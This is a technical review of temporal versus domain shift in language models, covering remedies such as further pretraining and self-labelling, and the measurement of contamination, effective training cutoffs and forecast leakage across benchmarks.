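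They then made 36 other versions of BERT, each with a million news comments from a single month, and tested every version on every month. The version trained on the matching month was always the best, but on average it beat the evenly spread version by only 1.03%. Longer gaps mattered more. On comments from December 2019, the April 2017 version had a pseudo-perplexity about 8% higher than the December 2019 version. In this experiment, adapting BERT to the right platform helped far more than closing a gap of nearly three years, though some of the 57% may come from the extra training itself. The balance could be different over decades, or on a platform closer to the original training text.

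A second argument for treating time as a domain is that some drift over time is a change of source. The clearest case is Common Crawl's expansion in 2017. When a model trained on crawls from before the expansion does worse on later ones, part of the decline is ordinary domain shift.

This can't be the whole explanation. The web collections were drifting before 2017 and continued to drift afterwards. Röttger and Pierrehumbert sampled the same forums throughout, in the same proportions, and still found that the version trained on a given month predicted that month's comments best. The people posting on those forums may have changed, but if that counts as a change of source, so does almost anything that could make text differ between dates.

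### Order, gradual drift and sudden bursts

Years have a natural order, unlike domains such as news, reviews and tweets. Thomas and colleagues found that loss rises smoothly as the training and test years move apart. A date therefore gives information that the name of a domain does not. For example, someone who has text from 2015 and 2019 can reasonably expect text from 2017 to resemble both.

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, made use of this order. They fine-tuned a model on text from one period and subtracted the original weights to get what they call a time vector:

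τₜ = θₜ − θ₀,

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θₜ for the weights after fine-tuning on period t. Vectors for neighbouring periods tended to lie close together. To make a model for 2017 from the vectors for 2015 and 2019, one could start with an equal mixture,

θ₀ + ½τ₂₀₁₅ + ½τ₂₀₁₉,

and then adjust the proportions. Nylund and colleagues report that such mixtures improved performance on the periods in between, and also on future ones, without any additional training. Anyone can average the weights of a model for recipes and a model for court rulings in the same way, but there is no body of text that obviously lies halfway between the two.

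Periods are a special kind of domain because they come in order, which makes them easier in this respect. But change is smooth only when averaged over many words, and a single word can behave differently. Röttger and Pierrehumbert tracked "ugh", the last piece BERT produces when it splits the name "Kavanaugh". It was never part of a name in their 2017 test comments. In September 2018, while the US Senate was considering Brett Kavanaugh for the Supreme Court, it was part of a name in 107 of 5,000 comments, and in October, when the Senate confirmed him, in 67. After that December it appeared at most nine times a month. Someone who extrapolated the rise up to September would have predicted still more mentions in October, and someone who interpolated between 2017 and 2019 would have missed the burst.

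### Text that does not exist yet

Developers who want a model for legal contracts can collect contracts, even if only unlabelled ones, but they can't collect next year's news. Without unlabelled text from the target period, they can't train on such text or use it to estimate D, the distance between the inputs in the error bound, in the usual way.

In domain adaptation, some text from the target domain is available during training, while in domain generalisation, which is harder, none is. Madaan and colleagues classify generalisation to later periods as a special case of domain generalisation. That seems right for models meant for future text, but a model meant for 18th-century letters is a case of domain adaptation, since the letters already exist and can be used in training.

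The problem is hard to manage because the future is only partly predictable from the past. In 2018, people knew that the United States would hold a presidential election in November 2020, so they could have predicted that words about voting would become more common that autumn. They could not have known who would win, or that "COVID-19" would be among the most important words of the year. Madaan and colleagues point out that without some assumption about how the data change, the future could differ from the past in any way, so no method can guarantee good performance on it. This is equally true of an unseen domain, but a developer can usually collect text from that domain, which is impossible for a future period.

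### The same question with a new answer

Over time, the correct answer to a question can change as well as the input, for example when a new person takes over an office. Suppose a model is trained, without seeing dates, on 1,000 documents that mention who holds a certain office. Of these, 900 name the old holder, and 100, written after a recent handover, name the new one.

Suppose 90% of a model's training documents name the old holder of an office and 10% name the new one. If the model must give a single answer, it does best on these documents by naming the old holder, which is correct for dates before the handover but wrong for later ones. If it gives probabilities, it does best by assigning 0.9 to the old holder and 0.1 to the new one. Its perplexity is then about 1.1 on the old name and 1/0.1 = 10 on the new one.

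Waiting for more data helps only slowly. If 100 more documents naming the new holder appeared each month, and none naming the old one, the two counts would be equal after eight months. Until then, an undated model retrained on all the documents would still give the wrong answer, even though every new document was correct.

The error bound shows what kind of problem this is. Take the time before the handover as the source and the time after it as the target, and consider a test consisting only of this question:

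| Answer of an undated model | Error before the handover | Error after it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old holder | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The new holder | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Anyone else | 100% | 100% | 200% |

λ is the smallest sum of error rates in the two periods that any one model can achieve, so it is 100%. D is zero because the question is worded the same way in both periods, so any two undated models disagree equally often in each. In a broader test, λ depends on how many answers have changed. If the answer has changed for 3% of the questions in each period and a model could get all the others right, λ is only 3%.

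Adding the date to the question turns a concept shift into a covariate shift. One model can now name the old holder for dates before the handover and the new holder for dates after it, so λ falls to zero. But if training ended before the handover, D rises from zero to 100%, because two models could agree on all earlier dates and disagree on all later ones. The training data would not show which of them was right. In the example, the 100 recent documents do show this, as long as the model can tell when they were written.

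The correct answer to a question can also differ between sources. "Who is the prime minister?" has one correct answer on a Canadian website and another on a British one, and adding the country to the question resolves the conflict just as adding a date does for answers that change over time. Differing answers therefore don't distinguish temporal shift from domain shift in principle. In practice, they are more common between periods than between sources, and text with next year's answer doesn't yet exist when training begins, whereas text with the Canadian and British answers does.

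### Further pretraining on text from another source

The argument about domains matters most when choosing a remedy. The simplest remedy for an unfamiliar domain is to continue pretraining the model on unlabelled text from that domain before fine-tuning it on a task. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tried this with RoBERTa on two tasks in each of four domains. As a control, they also continued pretraining on text from an irrelevant domain, such as product reviews before a biomedical task. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five runs.

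| Task | No further pretraining | Relevant domain | Irrelevant domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine: relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Biomedicine: roles of sentences in abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science: purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Computer science: relations between concepts | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| News: partisanship | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
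| News: topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews: helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Reviews: sentiment | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Extra training on text from the relevant domain raised the score on seven of the eight tasks, while text from an irrelevant domain lowered it on five, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. The biggest improvement, on classifying the purpose of citations, is one of the least certain, because that test set has only 139 examples and the scores varied by several points between runs.

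The gains from further pretraining tended to be larger on text that differed more from RoBERTa's original pretraining data. Scientific papers shared the least vocabulary with that data, and three of the four largest gains were on scientific tasks. On news, which RoBERTa already modelled well, further pretraining made it slightly worse at predicting hidden words.

Gururangan and colleagues also continued pretraining on only the unlabelled training examples for the task. This needs far less text, and on five of the eight tasks it beat pretraining on the whole domain. A developer preparing for a later period would need examples from that period to do the same.

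### Further pretraining on text from another time

Röttger and Pierrehumbert tested whether choosing text by date adds anything to choosing it by domain. The task was to identify which of five political forums a comment came from, where guessing would give an F1 of 20. Further pretraining on a million news comments from all dates raised F1 from 34.2 to 37.8 with 1,000 labelled comments, and from 43.2 to 44.0 with 20,000. Labelled comments from the right month improved the results, but unlabelled comments from the right month gave no clear advantage over a mixture of months.

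Their analysis of individual words suggests why. Proper nouns made up less than 5% of the hidden tokens but accounted for 37% of what BERT gained from text of the right month. The words whose prediction improved most were tied to events, such as the dismissal of Rex Tillerson as secretary of state or a craze for eating laundry detergent. Information about these events helped the model predict the comments but not tell the forums apart, presumably because members of all five were discussing the same news.

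Luu and colleagues tested the same remedy on four tasks over longer periods. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on unlabelled text from either the earliest or the latest period, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples. The table shows scores on the latest test period for models fine-tuned on the earliest period. Scores are F1, except for summarisation, which uses Rouge-L.

| Task | No further pretraining | Further pretraining on old text | Further pretraining on new text |
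|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician who tweeted | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| Type of a technical term | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Summary of a news article | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 |

The second and third columns of scores differ only in the date of the text. Date made a difference of 3.3 points for party, which is small compared with the 30 points gained from new labels. For technical terms, scientific text of either age helped a great deal, and its date made almost no difference. Adding scientific text therefore seems to remedy domain shift without doing anything specific about time. Reviews are an exception, because new text added 2.2 points more than old text even though the age of the labels hardly mattered.

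Ushio and Camacho-Collados compared pretrained models whose original training text already covered the test period with models whose text ended earlier. If training on text from the test period eliminated temporal shift, the first group should have gained less from newer labels. For finding and classifying names, the average gains were 3.5% for the first group and 3.8% for the second. For deciding what a name refers to, they were 2.1% and 1.9%, and for classifying topics, 2.0% and 0.6%. Small differences between the groups mean little because the models also differ in size and in their other training text, but there is no sign of the expected pattern.

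Thomas and colleagues provide more recent evidence, with a similar division between predicting text and doing a task. They continued pretraining their own models on scientific text from a single year. Five-year-old text gave worse results than current text at every cutoff. Training on the most recent year always gave the best results on the next year's PubMed abstracts, but on arXiv it did so in only 12 of 18 cases. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify the kind of weakness behind a software vulnerability. Taking all the labelled examples from the latest year, rather than the same number from all earlier years, raised accuracy on the following year by 2.6 points on average.

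Two ordinary explanations could account for the weaker effect of further pretraining on temporal shift, so these results don't show that it is a different kind of shift from domain shift. First, language often changes less over a few years than it does between platforms, which leaves less for further pretraining to correct. Second, unlabelled text shows how people write but not which label goes with what they write. GPT-2 could be trained on any number of tweets from 2020 without learning which party the people who wrote them belonged to. For the same reason, further pretraining should fail across domains wherever the labelling rules differ.

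### Letting the model label the new text

Agarwal and Nenkova found that self-labelling was a better use for unlabelled text from a later period. They fine-tuned a model on the oldest labelled examples, used it to label newer text, and fine-tuned a second model on both sets of examples. They compared this with retraining on new human labels and with further pretraining on the new text. The table shows each method's average gain in F1 over a model trained only on the oldest labels.

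| Model and method | Names in tweets | Negative reviews | Newspaper sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, new human labels | 1.14 | 4.70 | 9.37 |
| BERT, further pretraining | 0.84 | 1.43 | −0.01 |
| BERT, self-labelling | 2.27 | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| RoBERTa, new human labels | 1.39 | 2.49 | 5.83 |
| RoBERTa, further pretraining | −0.84 | 0.25 | −1.34 |
| RoBERTa, self-labelling | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

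Further pretraining clearly helped BERT on two tasks, a more favourable result than Röttger and Pierrehumbert's. It did not help on newspaper sections, and it made RoBERTa worse on two tasks. These figures come from a modified procedure, in which the model learns the task both before and after the further pretraining. The usual procedure caused a drastic drop in performance, which Agarwal and Nenkova attribute to having too little text. They had only 2,000 tweets for each year, while Röttger and Pierrehumbert had a million comments for each month. Agarwal and Nenkova's negative results are therefore weaker evidence against further pretraining than Röttger and Pierrehumbert's.

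Self-labelling helped in all six cases. On names, it even beat training on new human labels alone, but the comparison is uneven because the self-labelling model used the old human labels as well as the new text. Training on human labels from both periods worked better still.

Self-labelling can work when the first model labels most of the new text correctly. The correct labels in these tasks don't depend on the date, so what the first model had learned still applied. Self-labelling would not help when an office holder changes, because the first model would label each new question with the old name and the second model would learn that outdated answer.

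Replacing the pretrained model can improve results more than collecting new labels. At recognising names in tweets from 2019, a model built on the older GloVe word vectors scored 54.1 with labels from 2014 and 63.0 with labels from 2018. RoBERTa scored 77.8 with the 2014 labels. Better pretraining is the most likely reason, though RoBERTa's pretraining text was also newer and included news from the test period.

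### Methods designed for unseen domains

None of the remedies above works for a future period, because they all need text from the target. Domain generalisation methods do not. They look for whatever stays the same across the known domains, on the assumption that it will also hold in the next one. *Wild-Time* tests whether these methods work when the domains are time periods.

Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods, including ordinary training, on six tasks. Two use text. One is to assign *HuffPost* headlines to 11 news categories, and the other is to assign arXiv paper titles to 172 subjects. The researchers trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The table gives the average accuracy on later years for seven of the methods.

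| Method | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all past data together | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| Mixup: also train on blends of examples | 71.2 | 45.1 |
| CORAL: make the representations of different windows alike | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| GroupDRO: reduce the error on the worst window | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| IRM: find a predictor that suits every window | 70.2 | 35.8 |
| Fine-tuning on each period in order | 69.6 | 50.3 |
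| EWC: the same, but protect weights that mattered earlier | 69.4 | 50.4 |

For comparison, ordinary training reached 79.4% on held-out headlines from the training years and 53.8% on held-out titles. On headlines, all seven methods scored within two points of each other, and none came close to recovering the loss. On titles, the three methods that treat time windows as domains did worse than ordinary training, with IRM 10 points lower. The two methods that trained on the periods in order did more than four points better than ordinary training.

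The likely reason is that training in order leaves the model closest to the most recent data. Methods that treat all time windows alike lose this advantage, because they keep patterns that have held since the start and discard those that held only in recent years, even though the recent patterns may well hold next year. This is a sensible precaution for domains without an order, but it can discard the most useful evidence when the test data always come after the latest training data.

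The pattern did not hold on every task. When models used diagnosis and treatment codes to predict which hospital patients would die, all three window-based methods scored three to five points higher than ordinary training, and training in order scored about ten points lower. Yao and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is consistently more robust than ordinary training. They selected datasets with large, gradual drops in performance, so these drops don't show how much a typical task would lose.

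### Averaging and extrapolating past models

If change over time has a direction, a developer could try to extrapolate it instead of looking for what stays the same. The developer could save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, after training on each month's data, and the sequence of checkpoints might show how the weights will change next. Madaan and colleagues tested this idea with several ways of combining checkpoints, on news articles and the *Wild-Time* data, using only information available at the time.

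Suppose one of the weights was 0.50 in January and 0.54 in February, and the developer needs a model for March. Keeping the latest model leaves the weight at 0.54. Averaging the two checkpoints gives 0.52. Downscaling multiplies every weight by the same number below one, so a factor of 0.99 gives about 0.535. Extrapolation continues the latest change:

θ_March = θ_Feb + α · (θ_Feb − θ_Jan).

With α = 1 the weight becomes 0.58. A smaller α gives a more cautious step, and a negative one moves back towards January.

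None of these methods consistently beat the latest checkpoint. Averaging usually made predictions worse, probably because it brought back older patterns. Downscaling lowered perplexity on the news articles but did poorly on the *Wild-Time* data. It uses no information about the direction of change. Madaan and colleagues suggest that it helps by correcting the steady growth in the weights caused by training month after month.

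Extrapolation did worse than keeping the latest checkpoint. To check whether a poor choice of α was the cause, the team also chose it using future data, which a real developer would not have. The best value was often below one and sometimes negative, so the latest change in the weights predicted the next one poorly.

This contrasts with Nylund and colleagues, who report success on future periods. Madaan and colleagues attribute the difference to future data, which they say the time-vector method needs in two forms: unlabelled text from the future period, and labelled examples from it to choose the proportions of the mixture. If so, the earlier result is closer to domain adaptation than to forecasting. The method may still be useful for filling gaps in the past, where the text exists. The models in the newer study had at most 770 million parameters, and larger ones could behave differently.

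So far, knowing the order of periods has helped more with choosing recent data than with predicting the next change. A model trained last month is usually a good choice for next month, but nobody has found a reliable way to improve it by extrapolating from past changes.

### Time, users and places in the same set of prompts

It would help to measure temporal and domain shift on the same data, with the same models and scoring. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) come closest in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts by date, location and type of user. The user types depended on when a person first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent each day.

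For each comparison, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on prompts and OpenAI's responses to them. The matched copy was trained on the same kind of prompts as the test prompts, and the mismatched copy on another kind. GPT-4o judged which copy's response was better. The table averages the results for three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the remaining judgments were ties. MAUVE measures the similarity of two sets of prompts from 0 to 1, and two random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

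| What differed | MAUVE | Matched copy won | Mismatched copy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The comparison for time was not equivalent to those for user types and locations, which may partly explain why a change of users appeared far more damaging than the passage of time, even though the prompts differed slightly less. For user types and locations, the two copies shared no training prompts. For time, the matched copy was trained on every month up to the test month, and the mismatched copy on every month up to an earlier date. To test on month 5, for example, one copy might be trained on months 0 to 5 and the other on months 0 to 2. If both sample evenly from months of equal size, half of the matched copy's training prompts come from months also used to train the mismatched copy. This overlap would reduce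 the difference between the copies even if prompts were changing quickly.

In the comparisons between users and between locations, the mismatched copies won surprisingly rarely. Better training responses in one group can't explain this, because the study tested every pair of groups in both directions, and a copy with better training responses would have won even when it was mismatched. Repetition may be part of the explanation. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent variations on a template, so a matched copy may have trained on prompts nearly identical to its test prompts. In that case, the results would reflect familiarity with particular users' requests more than a general difference between groups.

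In the time comparisons, the matched copy's advantage tended to increase as the gap in months grew, which is consistent with the gradual drift in web text. A fair comparison between that advantage and the effect of a change of users would require two training sets of equal size with no months in common, and test prompts from people who appeared in neither set.

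## What a score on later test data can and cannot show

A common way to test for temporal shift is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff. If the model scores lower on the later questions, the language or the facts may have changed since training. But the later questions may also be harder, or the model may have seen the earlier questions and their answers during training.

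### One model on many periods, or many models on one

Researchers can test one model on questions from several periods, or several models on questions from one period. The table below compares three hypothetical models that differ only in their training data. The training data for all three included the 2022 test questions.

| Training data | Score on 2022 questions | Score on 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
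| Text up to 2022 | 80% | 66% |
| Text up to 2024, without the 2024 test questions | 80% | 68% |
| Text up to 2024, with the 2024 test questions | 80% | 74% |

The model in the top row scores 14 points lower on the 2024 questions, but only 2 of those points come from the age of its training text, the difference between the top two rows. Another 6 come from not having seen the 2024 questions, the difference between the bottom two rows. The other 6 come from the 2024 questions being harder, since the model in the bottom row still lost 6 points even though it had recent text and had seen both sets of questions. Someone who tested only the model in the top row might blame temporal shift for all 14 points.

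Lazaridou and colleagues could measure this last difference because they trained both models themselves and kept the test articles out of the training text. Luu and colleagues controlled for the difficulty of the test text by holding the test period fixed. Outsiders can't produce the middle row for a commercial model. They can compare released models with different cutoffs, but these usually differ in size and training method too, and the newer model's training data may include the test questions.

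Later test data can also be easier. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Your LLM Outdated?* that arXiv papers suddenly became easier for language models to predict around March 2024. They suggest that people had begun to write more like the models.

Questions whose answers haven't changed can help show whether later test data is simply harder. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested models on 29 versions of three Python libraries (collections of ready-made functions). On functions that had stayed the same, scores were nearly flat across versions. On functions that developers had added, removed or altered, most models did worse with newer versions. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on these than on the unchanged functions. A general rise in difficulty should have lowered scores on both groups. The decline did not depend on how close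 a version was to the model's training cutoff, so the cutoff alone can't explain it.

### Contamination and the drop at the cutoff

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or text that gives away their answers, in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when a test is public, because people post and discuss solutions online. Language changes gradually, so temporal shift alone should lower scores gradually. Contamination can make scores drop suddenly at the training cutoff, because the training data may include problems published just before it but not those published just after.

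In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose stated cutoff was September 2021. They used about 8,100 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and over 800 mathematical puzzles from Project Euler. They counted how often public code on GitHub mentioned each problem, and allowed for the site's difficulty rating.

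Among problems released before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of appearances raised GPT-4's odds of success by 4.5% on Codeforces and 47.8% on Project Euler. For Codeforces problems released after the cutoff, the number of appearances made no difference, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect of 4.5%. On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the 70 or so newer puzzles. Greater difficulty alone would not obviously explain why the link with GitHub disappeared.

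*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between programming languages. On tasks from after its training cutoff, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 19.2 points in Java, to 32.8%, and by 14.2 points in Scala, to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, its success rate was already low on earlier tasks and did not fall. This is consistent with contamination, although a low score has less room to fall.

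LiveCodeBench is a benchmark designed for such comparisons. It collects problems from programming contests and records when each was released. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, used it to compare older models with a group of models whose cutoffs were in 2025. For any date, they calculated

J = (model's score − group's score) before the date − (model's score − group's score) after it.

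If problems get harder for every model alike, both scores fall and J stays at zero. J was 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o at its cutoff of October 2023, and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its cutoff of April 2024. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the other five dates tested. A rise in difficulty shared by all models can't explain why these two fell behind at different times.

The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The team also made fill-in-the-blank questions directly from the abstracts of such papers. On one set of these, scores fell after the cutoff by 3.8 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet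 and 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B. On another set, tested with three other models, the drops were 0.7 to 2.3 points.

When the team had a language model reword LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, the clear drop in GPT-4's and GPT-4o's scores at the cutoff disappeared, probably because the new wording no longer matched the text in their training data. To check this, the team took 40 papers from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers to questions about them. The source paper ranked first in influence for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. A model's score may therefore show no drop at the cutoff even if the model was trained on the source of the questions.

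### Stated and effective cutoffs

All these comparisons depend on knowing when a model's knowledge ends, and the developer's stated date is only a rough guide. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version the model fits best. They collected monthly versions of nearly 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and found the month whose versions gave each model the lowest perplexity.

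Three models trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, fitted Wikipedia versions from that month best. RedPajama fitted versions from around mid-2019 best, although its training data included a copy from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that training data was from before 2023.

Part of the reason is that new web crawls contain many old pages. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss copies with small differences. In one dataset, Cheng and colleagues found two copies that differed only in their spacing. Removing duplicates can also make the problem worse. The Pile's creators had deliberately given the March 2020 Wikipedia triple weight. When developers trained a model on a version of the Pile without these repeats, the model's effective cutoff was earlier, because old copies from web crawls made up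 a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

This method needs access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used a statistical test to find dates when the models' scores dropped.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Scores dropped | Refusals after last drop |
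|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

The models' answers about their own training cutoffs were unreliable. When asked, Grok-4 answered November 2023 and GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021. A model trained to decline questions about recent events can also score zero on questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

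The first drops for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 and Mistral Medium 3 all fall within about a week of each other in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops for Claude Sonnet 4 may correspond to different stages of training, but four developers are unlikely to have changed their training data independently at the same point. The questions may have become harder from then on, or the developers may have relied on the same web text. When one model is tested on many periods, a change in difficulty can look like a cutoff or like temporal shift.

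Any single cutoff date also depends on a convention. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) places the actual cutoff at the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy for 2015–2020. If a model got 85% of the older questions right and guessing would give 25%, the threshold would be 55%. This rule gives a single date even when a model's knowledge declines gradually over a year.

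### Facts that a model could not know

A drop after the cutoff means different things for different questions. Some questions are about facts that nobody could have worked out beforehand. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) use such questions in *FinCutBench* to locate cutoffs, for example by asking what interest rate a central bank chose at a particular meeting. They write 200 questions for each month and fit a curve that starts high, slopes down and then stays low, which allows for a model's knowledge ending over a period instead of on a single day. On these questions, a low score for the newest months shows that training had ended, not that the model reasons badly about new material.

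A programming problem usually states everything needed to solve it, so a capable model could solve one published years after its training. If a model's score falls sharply on problems published after its training cutoff, that is a reason to suspect it had memorised solutions to the earlier ones.

Rewording also affects the two kinds of question differently. Zhang, Dev and colleagues reworded multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini's drop after the cutoff shrank only from 7.6 points to 5.0. Rewording can stop a model from recognising a question, but it can't supply news that the model never read. (The drops for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were smaller to begin with and mostly or entirely disappeared.)

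### Predicting events

Forecasts lie between these two cases. Nobody can know in advance who will win an election, but polls and past results indicate which outcomes are more likely. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark from questions on prediction markets, such as which range President Biden's approval rating would fall in on a given day. They used each model's release date as its cutoff, which ensures that later outcomes were not in its training data. Newer versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT were more accurate than older ones, but their accuracy also declined faster. This does not necessarily show that better models adapt less well, because they may have memorised more past outcomes, which would raise their accuracy only on questions about the past.

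In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions were settled before the earliest model cutoff and about 275 after the latest. They used the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of an event and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

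The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243, counting only predictions made in the first two weeks after each question opened, so the later questions were hardly any harder for people. Telling the models to use only what they knew before 2023 removed only 48% of the gap between earlier and later questions, so prompting can't make old questions a fair test of forecasting.

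The team also found questions that were old for one model and new for another:

| Model | Questions from the last quarter of 2024 | Questions after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (cutoff September 2024) | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (cutoff around the end of 2024) | 0.136 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better on the questions from late 2024 but slightly worse on the later ones, so better forecasting alone does not explain its lead on the earlier questions. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned the outcomes of those questions.

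Another possibility is what Zhang and Stadie call recency. A model with a December 2024 cutoff was trained on more of the news leading up to an event that month, which can improve its forecast even if the outcome wasn't in its training data. To show how much recency can matter, they tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did clearly better on the older half of the questions. Their advantage over human forecasters was up to 0.061 Brier points larger on that half than on the newer half.

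They also proved that scores before and after a cutoff can't separate the two effects without further information. Let m(g) be a model's average error on questions settled at time g relative to the cutoff, m₀(g) the error it would have had without knowing any outcomes, and L(g) the reduction from knowing them. Then

m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g).

Let m₀ be the model's error without leaked outcomes, and L the amount by which leaked outcomes reduce that error. L is zero after the cutoff, but before it we can measure only the difference, m₀ − L. If the measured error is 0.15, m₀ could be 0.15 with no leaked outcomes, or 0.25 with a reduction of 0.10. Testing on more questions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise but wouldn't show which explanation was right.

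One way to separate L from m₀ is to assume that m₀ changes smoothly, so that a sudden jump at the cutoff must come from L. Another is to compare the model with one that hasn't seen the outcomes but benefits equally from recent news. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose sharply at each model's cutoff, which is better evidence of leaked outcomes than the overall gap.

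Zhang and Stadie tested the idea by deliberately leaking outcomes into training data. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. At the artificial cutoff, the score dropped by 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and by 0.012 for the other.

Even a partial memory of an outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that then happened. Its squared error would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.09, a reduction of 75%. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth reduces the squared error by a fraction w(2 − w).

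Leakage in current models appears smaller than the simple gaps suggest. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with two models that had later cutoffs. GPT-5.5 did show a jump of 0.078 when compared with archived forecasts by two older GPT-5 models, but only 60 of the questions came from before its cutoff. The tests on the four models could reliably detect only jumps of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so smaller leaks remain possible.

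### Predicting the next score

Someone deciding whether to use a model may care more about how well it will do next year than about why its scores changed. Testing one model on many periods is well suited to that question. In the other half of their study, Thomas and colleagues treated a model's past scores as a time series to forecast.

Two versions of GPT-5.6 scored higher on later years of StreamingQA, which asks about news articles from 2007 to 2020, but lower on later years of SCIDOCA, where a model has to work out which papers a passage from a scientific article cites. The StreamingQA articles are all far older than the models, so the scores did not rise because the articles crossed a training cutoff. On both datasets, the latest year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's score.

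Evaluations usually combine questions of all ages into one score. Suppose a model scored 60, 64, 68 and 72 in four successive years and then 74 in the fifth. The average of the first four scores is 66, which misses the fifth by 8 points, while the fourth score misses it by 2. To see how often this matters, the team tested 13 open models. They also tested six of these in a "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering, for a total of 19 model setups. The 12 datasets covered medicine, law, finance, patents and other subjects. The table gives the average error in points and includes Chronos-2, a program that forecasts series of numbers. The LiveCodeBench row uses published scores for 28 models.

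| | Average of all past scores | Latest score | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 datasets, next year | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 12 datasets, next month | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, next month | 15.5 | 8.5 | 8.8 |

Predicting a later score from the latest past score instead of the average of past scores reduced the error by about a third for yearly scores, a fifth for monthly scores and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. Contamination could have produced the LiveCodeBench result, since an average that includes remembered problems would be too high for new ones. But the reduction was still 39.0% when both the past scores and the score to predict came only from months after each model's cutoff.

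Selecting a model by its old scores can also lead to the wrong choice. On the arXiv paper titles from *Wild-Time*, Llama 3.1 70B had the best average past score in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3-32B in thinking mode was the best model in 10 of them. Across the 12 datasets, selecting by the latest year's score identified the best model more often than selecting by the average.

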